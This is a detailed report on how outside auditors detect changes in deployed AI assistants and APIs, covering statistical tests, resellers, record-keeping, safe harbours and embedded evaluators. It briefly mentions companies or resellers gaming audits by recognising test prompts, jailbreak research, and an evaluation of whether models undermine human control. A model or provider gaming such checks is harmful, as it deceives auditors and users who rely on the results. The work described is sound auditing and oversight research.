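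Once a model is retired, other researchers can still rescore the saved replies, which would reveal a bad rubric or a careless judge, but they can't collect new replies to find out whether the originals were typical. They can run the same prompts on the model's successor, but that doesn't check the original result. If an audit found unsafe advice in 12% of replies and a repeat on the successor finds 4%, the company may have fixed the problem, or the first figure may have been too high. Google responded to the US government's covert tests by saying that they had used earlier models. A company can say this about almost any published audit, and once the old model is retired, nobody can test whether the newer one is better.

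For someone deciding whether to use an assistant today, the result from the newer version is more useful than the result from the version it replaced. Repeating an audit exactly matters more when it supports an accusation or a legal claim about what the product did at a particular time.

Models with downloadable weights are an exception, since an auditor can keep a copy and run it years later with the same software and numerical precision. The copy preserves the model but not the app around it. It can still help in audits of closed assistants if the auditor includes it in every round. If its scores stay the same, a change in the closed assistant's scores is unlikely to come from the prompts or the judge. GPT-4o's steady results served the same purpose in the comparison of August with October.

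## Statistical tests for a changed model

Suppose an auditor sends an assistant the same borderline medical question 100 times in March and 100 times in June. The assistant refuses 12 times in March and 25 times in June. Replies vary from run to run, so the two counts would probably have differed a little even if the assistant had not changed. A statistical test estimates how often this variation alone would produce a gap at least this large.

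### A permutation test on two dates

If the assistant hasn't changed, the date on each reply is an arbitrary label, and shuffling the labels should make no difference. A permutation test works as follows:

1. Put all 200 replies, including the 37 refusals, into one pool.
2. Shuffle the pool and deal it into two groups of 100.
3. Record the difference in refusals between the groups.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
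5. Calculate the share of shuffles with a difference of at least 13 in either direction. This share is the p-value.

Here it comes to about 0.03. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is quicker and gives a similar answer:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates on the two dates, p is the rate in the pool (18.5%) and n is the number of runs on each date. This gives a z of about 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.02. The size of the increase is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 24 percentage points.

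Shuffling works with any measure of difference, including measures that have no convenient formula. Most of the methods below depend on it.

The test can mislead if the auditor collects each set of replies in a single afternoon. A temporary server fault on one of those afternoons could make the replies differ between the two dates, and the test can't distinguish that from a lasting change. Spreading the runs for each set over several days makes this error less likely.

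### Testing 20 prompts at once

If the medical question was one of 20 prompts, its p-value of 0.02 needs a correction for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and slightly stricter than Holm's method, divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The rise from 12 refusals in March to 25 in June doesn't meet this threshold, which would have required at least 30 refusals in June.

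Missing the threshold doesn't prove that nothing changed. More data would help, and the auditor can send the question again in June, but the March version may no longer be available. If the auditor picked this prompt because its gap was the largest of the 20, the March count may also have been low by luck.

A better approach is to choose one overall measure, such as the total number of refusals, before looking at the results. If refusals rise from 12 to 15 on each of 20 prompts, no single prompt comes close to significance, but the total rises from 240 to 300 in 2,000 runs, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. The auditor should shuffle replies only within each prompt, so that differences between prompts don't add noise. Increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others in the total, but adding up the absolute changes avoids this.

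### Comparing the wording of replies

Counting refusals ignores everything else in a reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording itself. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from two sources, P and Q, which can be two companies' APIs or one API on two dates. The test then estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

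Here p and p′ are two replies from P, q and q′ are two from Q, E means the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues tried several versions of k, and the most sensitive counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token.

Suppose that, on average, two March replies match at 20 of their 50 positions, two June replies match at 22, and a March reply matches a June reply at 18. Without its scaling factor, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. If the model had not changed, replies from different months would match about as often as replies from the same month, and the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test shows whether 6 is unusually large.

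Gao and colleagues checked the method on open models that they had altered, either by rounding the weights or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, but the rate varied widely. The test always detected 8-bit rounding in Llama-3 70B, but it detected the same rounding in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. Passing a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model is unchanged.

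"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" applied a statistical test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for Meta's Llama models, and the replies from 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Anyone can download those weights, but an auditor of a closed model has no such reference and can only compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones.

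### Comparing token probabilities

Finding small changes from sampled text takes many replies. If a token's probability rises from 60% to 61%, an auditor who counts how often it appears needs about 37,000 replies on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, from which the auditor can read the shift almost directly.

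Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities that come with it. The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The researchers therefore repeat the request and calculate

S = (1/m) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

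where ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and m is the number of different tokens in the lists. If a token is missing from one list, they give it the lowest value in that list. A permutation test then turns S into a p-value.

TinyChange, a benchmark built to measure the method's sensitivity, contains 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. The changes range from a single step of extra training to the removal of many weights. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that the method produces a higher score for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

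| Method | AUC | Hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the evidence that log probabilities are better on average is weak. The difference in cost is clear, and the log-probability method also did much better on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half of the weights for Model Equality Testing. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights very little.

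The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reply per prompt each hour. At that rate, collecting ten earlier replies and ten later ones to compare takes many hours.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They recorded a suspected change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

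None of the companies confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Shifts of 12 standard deviations are unlikely to be due to chance, but their cause remains unknown.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights. Most of the monitoring was of companies that host such models, but their rate of suspected changes was also higher, at about 1.1 per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together. OpenAI had none on its 19 endpoints.

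The method needs an API that returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. A company can also make the method more expensive by ruling out one-token requests, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

### Prompts on which two answers tie

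A method from February 2026 achieves similar sensitivity using only the text of the replies. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but on a few, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and server conditions decide between them. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these prompts border inputs and use them in three steps:

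1. Send a large number of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that gave more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times to record its usual mix of answers.
3. At every later check, send each one three times and compare the new answers with the usual mix.

The simplest rule would be to report a change whenever an answer appears in one set and not in the other. If k answers are equally likely, the chance of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

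k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of earlier and later replies. With two tied answers, 50 earlier replies and three later ones, this comes to 25%, because three replies will often agree by luck. The researchers therefore calculate the total variation distance for each prompt,

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

where p_i and q_i are the shares of answer i before and after, and average it over the five prompts. By luck alone, all three replies would agree on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

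On an expanded version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only text needed $67 to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking costs $0.14, but that covers one request an hour, while the $2.20 covers a complete test of 15 requests every hour, so the two cost about the same per request.

The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of them. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. The trial counted only changes with at least four days of steady results on each side, so it would have missed a fault that lasted a weekend.

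### Testing a reseller

Some auditors reach a model through a reseller, which is supposed to pass requests on to the model's maker but could save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three such services. On tests of mathematics and science, replies from one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from OpenAI's own. A study that used that reseller might have attributed results to GPT-5 that came from something else.

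Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a cheaper test from October. It uses five prompts that request an arbitrary choice, such as a letter, number or colour from a list. Models have marked favourites, and the favourites differ between models. The auditor sends each prompt 1,000 times to the official API and 50 times to the reseller, then compares the counts for each prompt with

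χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is how often an answer appeared in one of the two sets and E is how often it should have appeared if both had the same preferences. This gives one p-value per prompt, and the auditor combines the five:

T = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(½ − p_j)]

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The formula gives a very small p-value far more weight than the others. If the five p-values are 0.0004, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, their plain average is 0.44, but the combined p-value is 0.002. A single prompt can therefore reveal a difference between the models even when the other four do not.

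Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and the results were clearly separate from those for the genuine models. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Once the reference replies had been collected, each test cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

Miao and colleagues found that a genuine model can fail the test when its settings change. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the tests. DeepSeek's model almost never passed under moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly. A failed test therefore shows that the reseller's service differs from the official one, but the only difference could be an added system prompt. For the same reason, the test can't establish whether an app and an API run the same model. A dishonest reseller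 could also learn to recognise the five prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

These tests detect differences in output, and many differences have no consequence for users. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change flagged in December 2025 at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes found by log-probability tracking was probably only a change in how the software converts tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. When Gao and colleagues compared companies' endpoints on a coding test, the distance between two endpoints' replies explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

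OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind a reply. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations over two months and concluded that no model name, even that of a dated snapshot, was stable enough to identify one system. Log-probability tracking found no changes at OpenAI. Both results can be right, because a new server configuration may produce a new code while barely affecting the probabilities. Treating every new code as a new model would therefore mean rerunning the audit constantly.

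The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious. A stricter filter for messages about self-harm or a new rule for moving distressed users to another model wouldn't change the reply to "x". A new system prompt in the app wouldn't affect the API. Even a test on relevant questions can miss a change if it reports only one number. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested a Claude model whose maker promises fixed weights and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one had stayed exactly the same.

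Rare failures are hard to track with any method. If the rate of dangerous advice doubles from 1% to 2%, an auditor needs about 2,300 independent replies on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A cheap test is useful for prompting a full audit, but the auditor should also repeat the full audit on a schedule, even if the cheap test detects no change.

### A repeated panel for an app

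Consumer apps return no log probabilities and don't let users set the temperature, which rules out the two cheapest methods. Model Equality Testing and the reseller test each need about 250 replies, which would take five hours at Wang and colleagues' pace of 50 messages an hour. Both are feasible, but a change in formatting style would also produce a positive result. For an audit of default behaviour, it is usually best to repeat a fixed set of the audit's own questions on a schedule.

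Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, ran such a panel in the apps of Mistral, Gemini and Claude. Twice a day for 30 days, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, along with 15 possible reforms. Every run used a new temporary chat, and the second followed immediately after the first. Vasilyev could then compare two averages:

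same-day noise = average of |score in run 1 − score in run 2|

drift after d days = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

For the presidential actions, same-day noise was 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this extra difference to the order of the items, which changed daily but was the same for both runs on a given day. An auditor using same-day noise as the benchmark would have mistaken the effect of reordering for a change in the chatbot. Auditors should either keep the order fixed or vary it as much within a day as between days.

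After that jump, drift grew slowly for every configuration except Mistral's, where it rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of one mid-month change to the service. The panel revealed two other changes. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out. All three changes showed up little or not at all in the apps.

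The Sonnet change was present on 18–21 September and again on 23–24 September, so a panel run every Tuesday would have missed it. Kirgis and colleagues had results only from August and October, which showed that GPT-5's behaviour had reversed but not when. Running a short panel daily is better for dating a change than running a long one monthly. Vasilyev also asked the Claude models each day when their knowledge ended, which costs almost nothing, and the answers revealed the Sonnet change. Such answers may be wrong, but a sudden change in them is a reason to look more closely.

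Frequent testing creates its own false alarms. A daily test with a 5% threshold would produce about 18 a year for an assistant that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to accumulate the evidence and raise an alarm at the first time

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b}

where W_t summarises all the results up to time t, and the auditor sets b high enough to make false alarms rare. Leshin and colleagues use e-values for this. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. If that holds for each new test, whatever the earlier results were, the auditor can multiply the e-values together as they arrive, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 without a real change.

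These tests are slow to detect small changes. Leshin and colleagues altered a model on their own server during hourly testing. The next test detected a switch to a different model, a newer version, new software or coarser rounding, but a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 tests to detect.

The panel should include some questions whose answers users depend on, such as whether a reply to someone in distress mentions a crisis line. The auditor should also keep some questions unpublished, because a provider could tune a new version to reproduce the old answers on tests it expects. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this as a possible threat, not as something a company has done.

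A change in the scores can also come from the auditor's own tools. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a model judge with a newer version had an effect whose size and direction depended on the kind of text. A correction measured on one panel may therefore be wrong for another. It is safer to save the old replies and have one judge score them together with the new ones.

The auditor can catch other faults in those tools by running the panel on an unchanged open-weight model alongside the app. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested a similar pair, GPT-4o-mini through the API and a Llama model on a local machine, but to compare how much their answers varied. It also excluded refusals. An auditor should include them, because excluding them would have hidden the rise from 12 refusals to 25.

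The auditor should not simply subtract the local model's change from the app's, because that adds the local model's random variation to the result. Suppose the local model refuses ten times in 100 on both dates. Its change is zero, but including its uncertainty reduces the app's z from 2.4 to 1.9, which is no longer significant. Running the local model 1,000 times on each date would remove most of this added variation, and local runs cost very little. The local model's replies don't pass through the app's website, however, so a person still has to compare some of the saved pages with the extracted text.

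## Records, repeat audits and access for outside researchers

A company can dispute an audit by objecting that the auditor miscounted, tested the wrong model or asked unfair questions. By then it may have changed the product. Settling the dispute depends on what the auditor saved and what the company lets outsiders test.

### Three ways to check an audit

People who doubt a result can reanalyse the saved replies, repeat the procedure on the current product, or test the conclusion with a different study design.

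Reanalysing the replies requires only the auditor's files and can reverse a conclusion, as it did for GPT-4's code when Chen and colleagues removed the formatting marks. But if a server fault affected the replies on the day of the test, its effects will be present in every later analysis of them.

A repeat audit of a closed app always tests the current product. If the result is the same, the behaviour has probably persisted. A different result doesn't show whether the first audit was right, because the product may have changed since then.

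An audit with a different design can show that the first one measured the wrong thing, as Narayanan and Kapoor's test of GPT-4 on composite numbers did. They could run it because developers still had access to both snapshots. For an app, a redesigned audit has the same problem as a repeat if the results disagree. Agreement is more informative, because two audits with different prompts, accounts and scorers are unlikely to share a mistake.

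The best time to check an app audit is before publication, while the product is probably still the same. A second team can follow the written procedure in the same week, using its own accounts and scorers. Suppose the first team found unsafe advice in 12% of replies. If that rate is correct, the second team should find roughly 15 to 33 unsafe replies in a random sample of 200. If the true rate is 4%, it should find about eight. Collecting the sample takes four hours at 50 messages an hour.

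Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that an oversight body could check auditors by having another auditor with equivalent access redo the work. They also want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and they want the finding to lapse when one of those conditions changes. Outside auditors can't see most such changes in an app, so they should at least limit their findings to the dates of the test.

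### What to record

Each reply needs its own entry in the audit's records. This invented example is for one reply to the ibuprofen question:

| Field | Example entry | Objection it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "can i take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets"; wording 7 of 20 | The question was leading |
| Transcript | Every message in full, plus the saved page | The app showed a warning that the auditor missed |
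| Conversation ID | The code in the page's address | The auditor made up the reply |
| Time | Sent 14:03:10, finished 14:03:31 UTC, 12 November 2026 | The company had already fixed the fault |
| Account and plan | Account C, nine days old; free plan; adult category before and after | The account was in the teen version |
| Region and language | Registered and connected in Canada; English | The app works differently there |
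| Settings | Memory on but empty; no custom instructions; default tone | The user's history caused the answer |
| Displayed model | "Standard" in the menu; no name beside the reply | The auditor picked an outdated model |
| Tools | Web search ran; copies of both cited pages saved | The mistake came from a website |
| Attempts | First timed out after 90 seconds; second succeeded; both saved | A retry replaced the app's real behaviour |
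| Status | Included | The auditor left out good answers |
| Score | Fail under item 2 of rubric version 3; both scorers agreed | The reply was acceptable |
| Code | Version of the collection and analysis software | The auditor miscounted |

The recorded model name is the one the user saw, but the product may have routed the question to another model. The company can use the conversation ID to look up which model answered, if it has kept its logs. The auditor can publish a hash of the files each evening. This lets others check that the files existed by then and haven't been altered since, but it doesn't prove that the app wrote the replies.

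Excluding even a few replies can change the result. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 replies, excludes 40 as technical failures and finds that 96 of the remaining 960 (10%) are unsafe. The rate across all 1,000 would be 13.6% if all 40 excluded replies were unsafe and 9.6% if none were. Readers can work out this range only if the auditor publishes the number of exclusions, and they need the saved pages to narrow it.

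Wang and colleagues published much of this information for their comparison of apps and APIs. They gave the collection dates for every combination of model and benchmark, listed the API model they matched to each app model, and released their collection software. Their paper is inconsistent about whether 200 of the questions were each asked in a new chat or shared one, which a conversation ID for each reply would have resolved.

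Even a complete record doesn't show how many analyses the auditor tried before choosing one, and each extra attempt raises the risk of a false alarm. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. The auditor can still report something unexpected, but readers will know the audit wasn't set up to test it.

Publishing everything can be irresponsible, because prompts from real users can contain personal details and a successful attack may have produced usable instructions. In those cases the auditor can publish the scores and redacted transcripts, and let a university archive show the rest to qualified researchers.

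### Publishing the test prompts

Publishing the prompts lets other people reuse them and judge whether they were fair. It also lets a company train its next model on them or write a filter for them. The assistant could then do better on the test without improving on similar questions.

Keeping test prompts secret protects them only partly, because every test sends them to the company that runs the assistant. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's prompts and replies without consent. This suits an auditor with a contract, but one using ordinary accounts can't ask for it without revealing which accounts are theirs. Where the app lets users keep their chats out of training, the auditor can use that setting and record that it differs from the default.

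Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding canary data, such as a unique made-up string, to the test set. If a later model can complete the string, it has probably trained on the file. The string should go in the published file and not in the messages sent to the model, where it would make an ordinary question look like a test. If a model can't complete the string, that is only weak evidence that it didn't train on the prompts, since the company may have removed the string and kept them.

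Another check is to publish a random half of the prompts and withhold the rest. Suppose an audit has 1,000 prompts, and 12% of each half produce unsafe replies. A year later, the rate is 4% for the published half and 11% for the withheld half. The gap is about four standard errors, and because the split was random, the most likely explanation is that the company tuned the assistant to the published prompts. If both rates had fallen to 4%, the improvement would probably extend to similar questions.

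However, the company's chat logs from the first audit contain both halves. If the company trained on these logs, both rates could fall without any wider improvement. New prompts written in the same way would reveal this. Harvey and colleagues generate their dialect prompts instead of taking them from an existing collection, so another auditor can use their method to make a new set.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

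Even a sound audit procedure may break the company's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may deter outside evaluation. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

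A university that tests ChatGPT's medical advice isn't building a rival product, so those five clauses create a legal risk for it but don't clearly prohibit the test. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic used such a clause in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to its API, and that press coverage mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Because OpenAI is a direct competitor, the case is poor evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

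Rules against prohibited content affect more auditors. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of the leading AI products banned jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards, even for research. An audit of ordinary requests doesn't need jailbreaks, but it may include a blunt request for something dangerous to test whether the assistant refuses. An automatic filter can't identify the reason for a request.

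Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it copied existing work. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

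The evidence from Longpre and colleagues doesn't show how often suspensions happen. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, and they drew on informal discussions among people who already did such work, which left out anyone the risk had deterred from starting. Some researchers also said they chose milder topics to avoid trouble, which would leave the most serious failures the least studied.

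Suspensions can also bias an audit's results. If the accounts that send the riskiest questions are suspended first, the remaining replies will make the assistant look safer than it is. The auditor should report how many planned questions each suspension prevented, and on which topics.

Lawsuits are a more remote danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues say it is legally complicated how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on AI models. That uncertainty may be enough to stop a small research group's project.

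### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the company agrees not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its published policy for reporting faults. The company treats their work as authorised and waives any conflicting terms of service.

The second promise, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, runs an open appeals process and restores wrongly suspended accounts. It also offers access for research, has proposals reviewed independently, and doesn't block projects because they might be bad for business.

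In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers and avoid harming users. They report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across someone else's private data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours covered only traditional security research and left the company to decide. A company's promise also can't prevent criminal prosecution, for instance for generating images that are illegal whatever the purpose.

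Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what someone did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a false claim would fail. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for suspensions, because the company has to decide during the conversation whether to stop a possible attack.

They acknowledge that difficulty and offer two solutions. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance and give them API keys that the company can trace. Alternatively, the company could review suspensions afterwards through the appeals process.

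For an audit of default behaviour, appeals work better than advance approval. Advance approval shows the company which accounts belong to researchers, and it might apply different filters to them. API keys also don't give access to the app. With appeals, the auditor's accounts look like any others until the auditor has to appeal. But a slow appeal would leave a gap in a daily panel, so the company would need to commit to a deadline for deciding appeals.

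Privacy is a weaker objection to testing an assistant than to giving researchers real users' conversations. An auditor who uses invented people and asks about ibuprofen doesn't see anyone else's information. If other people's information does appear by accident, the auditor has a duty to stop and delete it.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Two years later, Abraham and Bucknall, as well as Brundage and colleagues, were still calling for safe harbours, which suggests that voluntary promises had not solved the problem.

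Brundage and colleagues want protection against both lawsuits and suspensions, but warn against rules that would leave neither the company nor the auditor liable for harm. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking, possibly limited to researchers who disclose their methods, have non-commercial aims and notify the company within a set period. The non-commercial condition could exclude NewsGuard, which is a business. Researchers should notify the company only after collecting their data, or it would know which accounts to watch.

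### Making the product easier to audit

A safe harbour would protect people who test an assistant, but it wouldn't tell them which version they had tested or let them return to it. Other remedies would help with that:

| Remedy | What it would allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned app configuration | Repeating an audit on the same version | The company has to keep old versions running |
| Version label on each reply | Seeing when the product changed | The old version is still gone |
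| Research endpoint that reproduces the app | Sending thousands of prompts to the app's model, instructions and filters | It may differ from the real app |
| Legal access to data | Learning how many users have each configuration | It covers past use, not new questions |
| Auditors inside the company | Checking logs, filters and internal tests | The public may not see the evidence |

Version labels would probably give the most benefit for the least effort. The label would have to change whenever the system prompt, filters or router changed, not just when the weights did. It could be an arbitrary code, so the company wouldn't have to reveal its instructions. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to update it. Brundage and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a company prove facts about a system without exposing it, but these still require too much computing for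 large-scale use.

A pinned configuration would help more, because an auditor could return to the version that gave the disputed answers. Offering pinned versions to every user would be expensive, but a company could keep each version for a few months and give access only to people checking an audit.

A research endpoint is an API that behaves like the app. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the app's behaviour from outside by adding publicly circulating system prompts to the API, but this didn't bring the API's scores closer to the app's. The company has the missing parts, so it could build one. The endpoint could also return a log showing which model answered, which memories the system retrieved and whether a filter intervened. This would address Neumann and Singh's criticism that auditors skip the layers between the model and the finished product.

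Researchers would still have to compare a research endpoint with the real app. Some posts shown to sock-puppet accounts on social media were missing from the platforms' research APIs, and an AI company could give researchers a more cautious version of its assistant than the public gets. Sending a random sample of the same prompts through ordinary accounts would reveal any large difference.

European law gives researchers some access to data but no general right to such an endpoint. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service. Where it applies, researchers could ask for the number of users on each plan and model, which they need to calculate a failure rate for all users.

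The EU's AI Act requires companies to document and monitor general-purpose models, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that European rules often don't define which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure or evaluation. Individuals can also request their own data. The people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Dash and colleagues obtained those histories this way.

### Auditors inside companies

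In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

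METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

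Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't analyse it. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. By contrast, anyone can read the replies in an audit of an app, but nobody outside the company can see what produced them.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements that cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a few models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more.

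Transluce accepts no payment and keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. It will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both conclude that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

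So far, these evaluators have not described any work on consumer apps. METR studied the speed of AI research, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and use inside the company. The safeguards OpenAI mentions could include filters that ChatGPT users encounter, but checking a filter is different from testing what the whole app tells an ordinary user.

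This focus makes sense because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model, when outsiders can't test anything. The man asking about ibuprofen has a different problem, which outsiders can already investigate.

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that would also cover false medical information, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. They set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they confirm that the system they examine is the one the company has deployed. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and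 Transluce, who know this work well but could benefit from demand for it.

Auditors inside a company could help with app audits without taking them over. An outside team would collect replies through ordinary accounts, then give the conversation IDs to an inside auditor, who would look up which model, instructions and filters produced each reply. The inside auditor could report whether the test accounts had received the standard product without publishing any of the company's instructions. Because the outside team would hand over the IDs only after collecting the replies, the company couldn't use them to give those accounts special treatment during the test.
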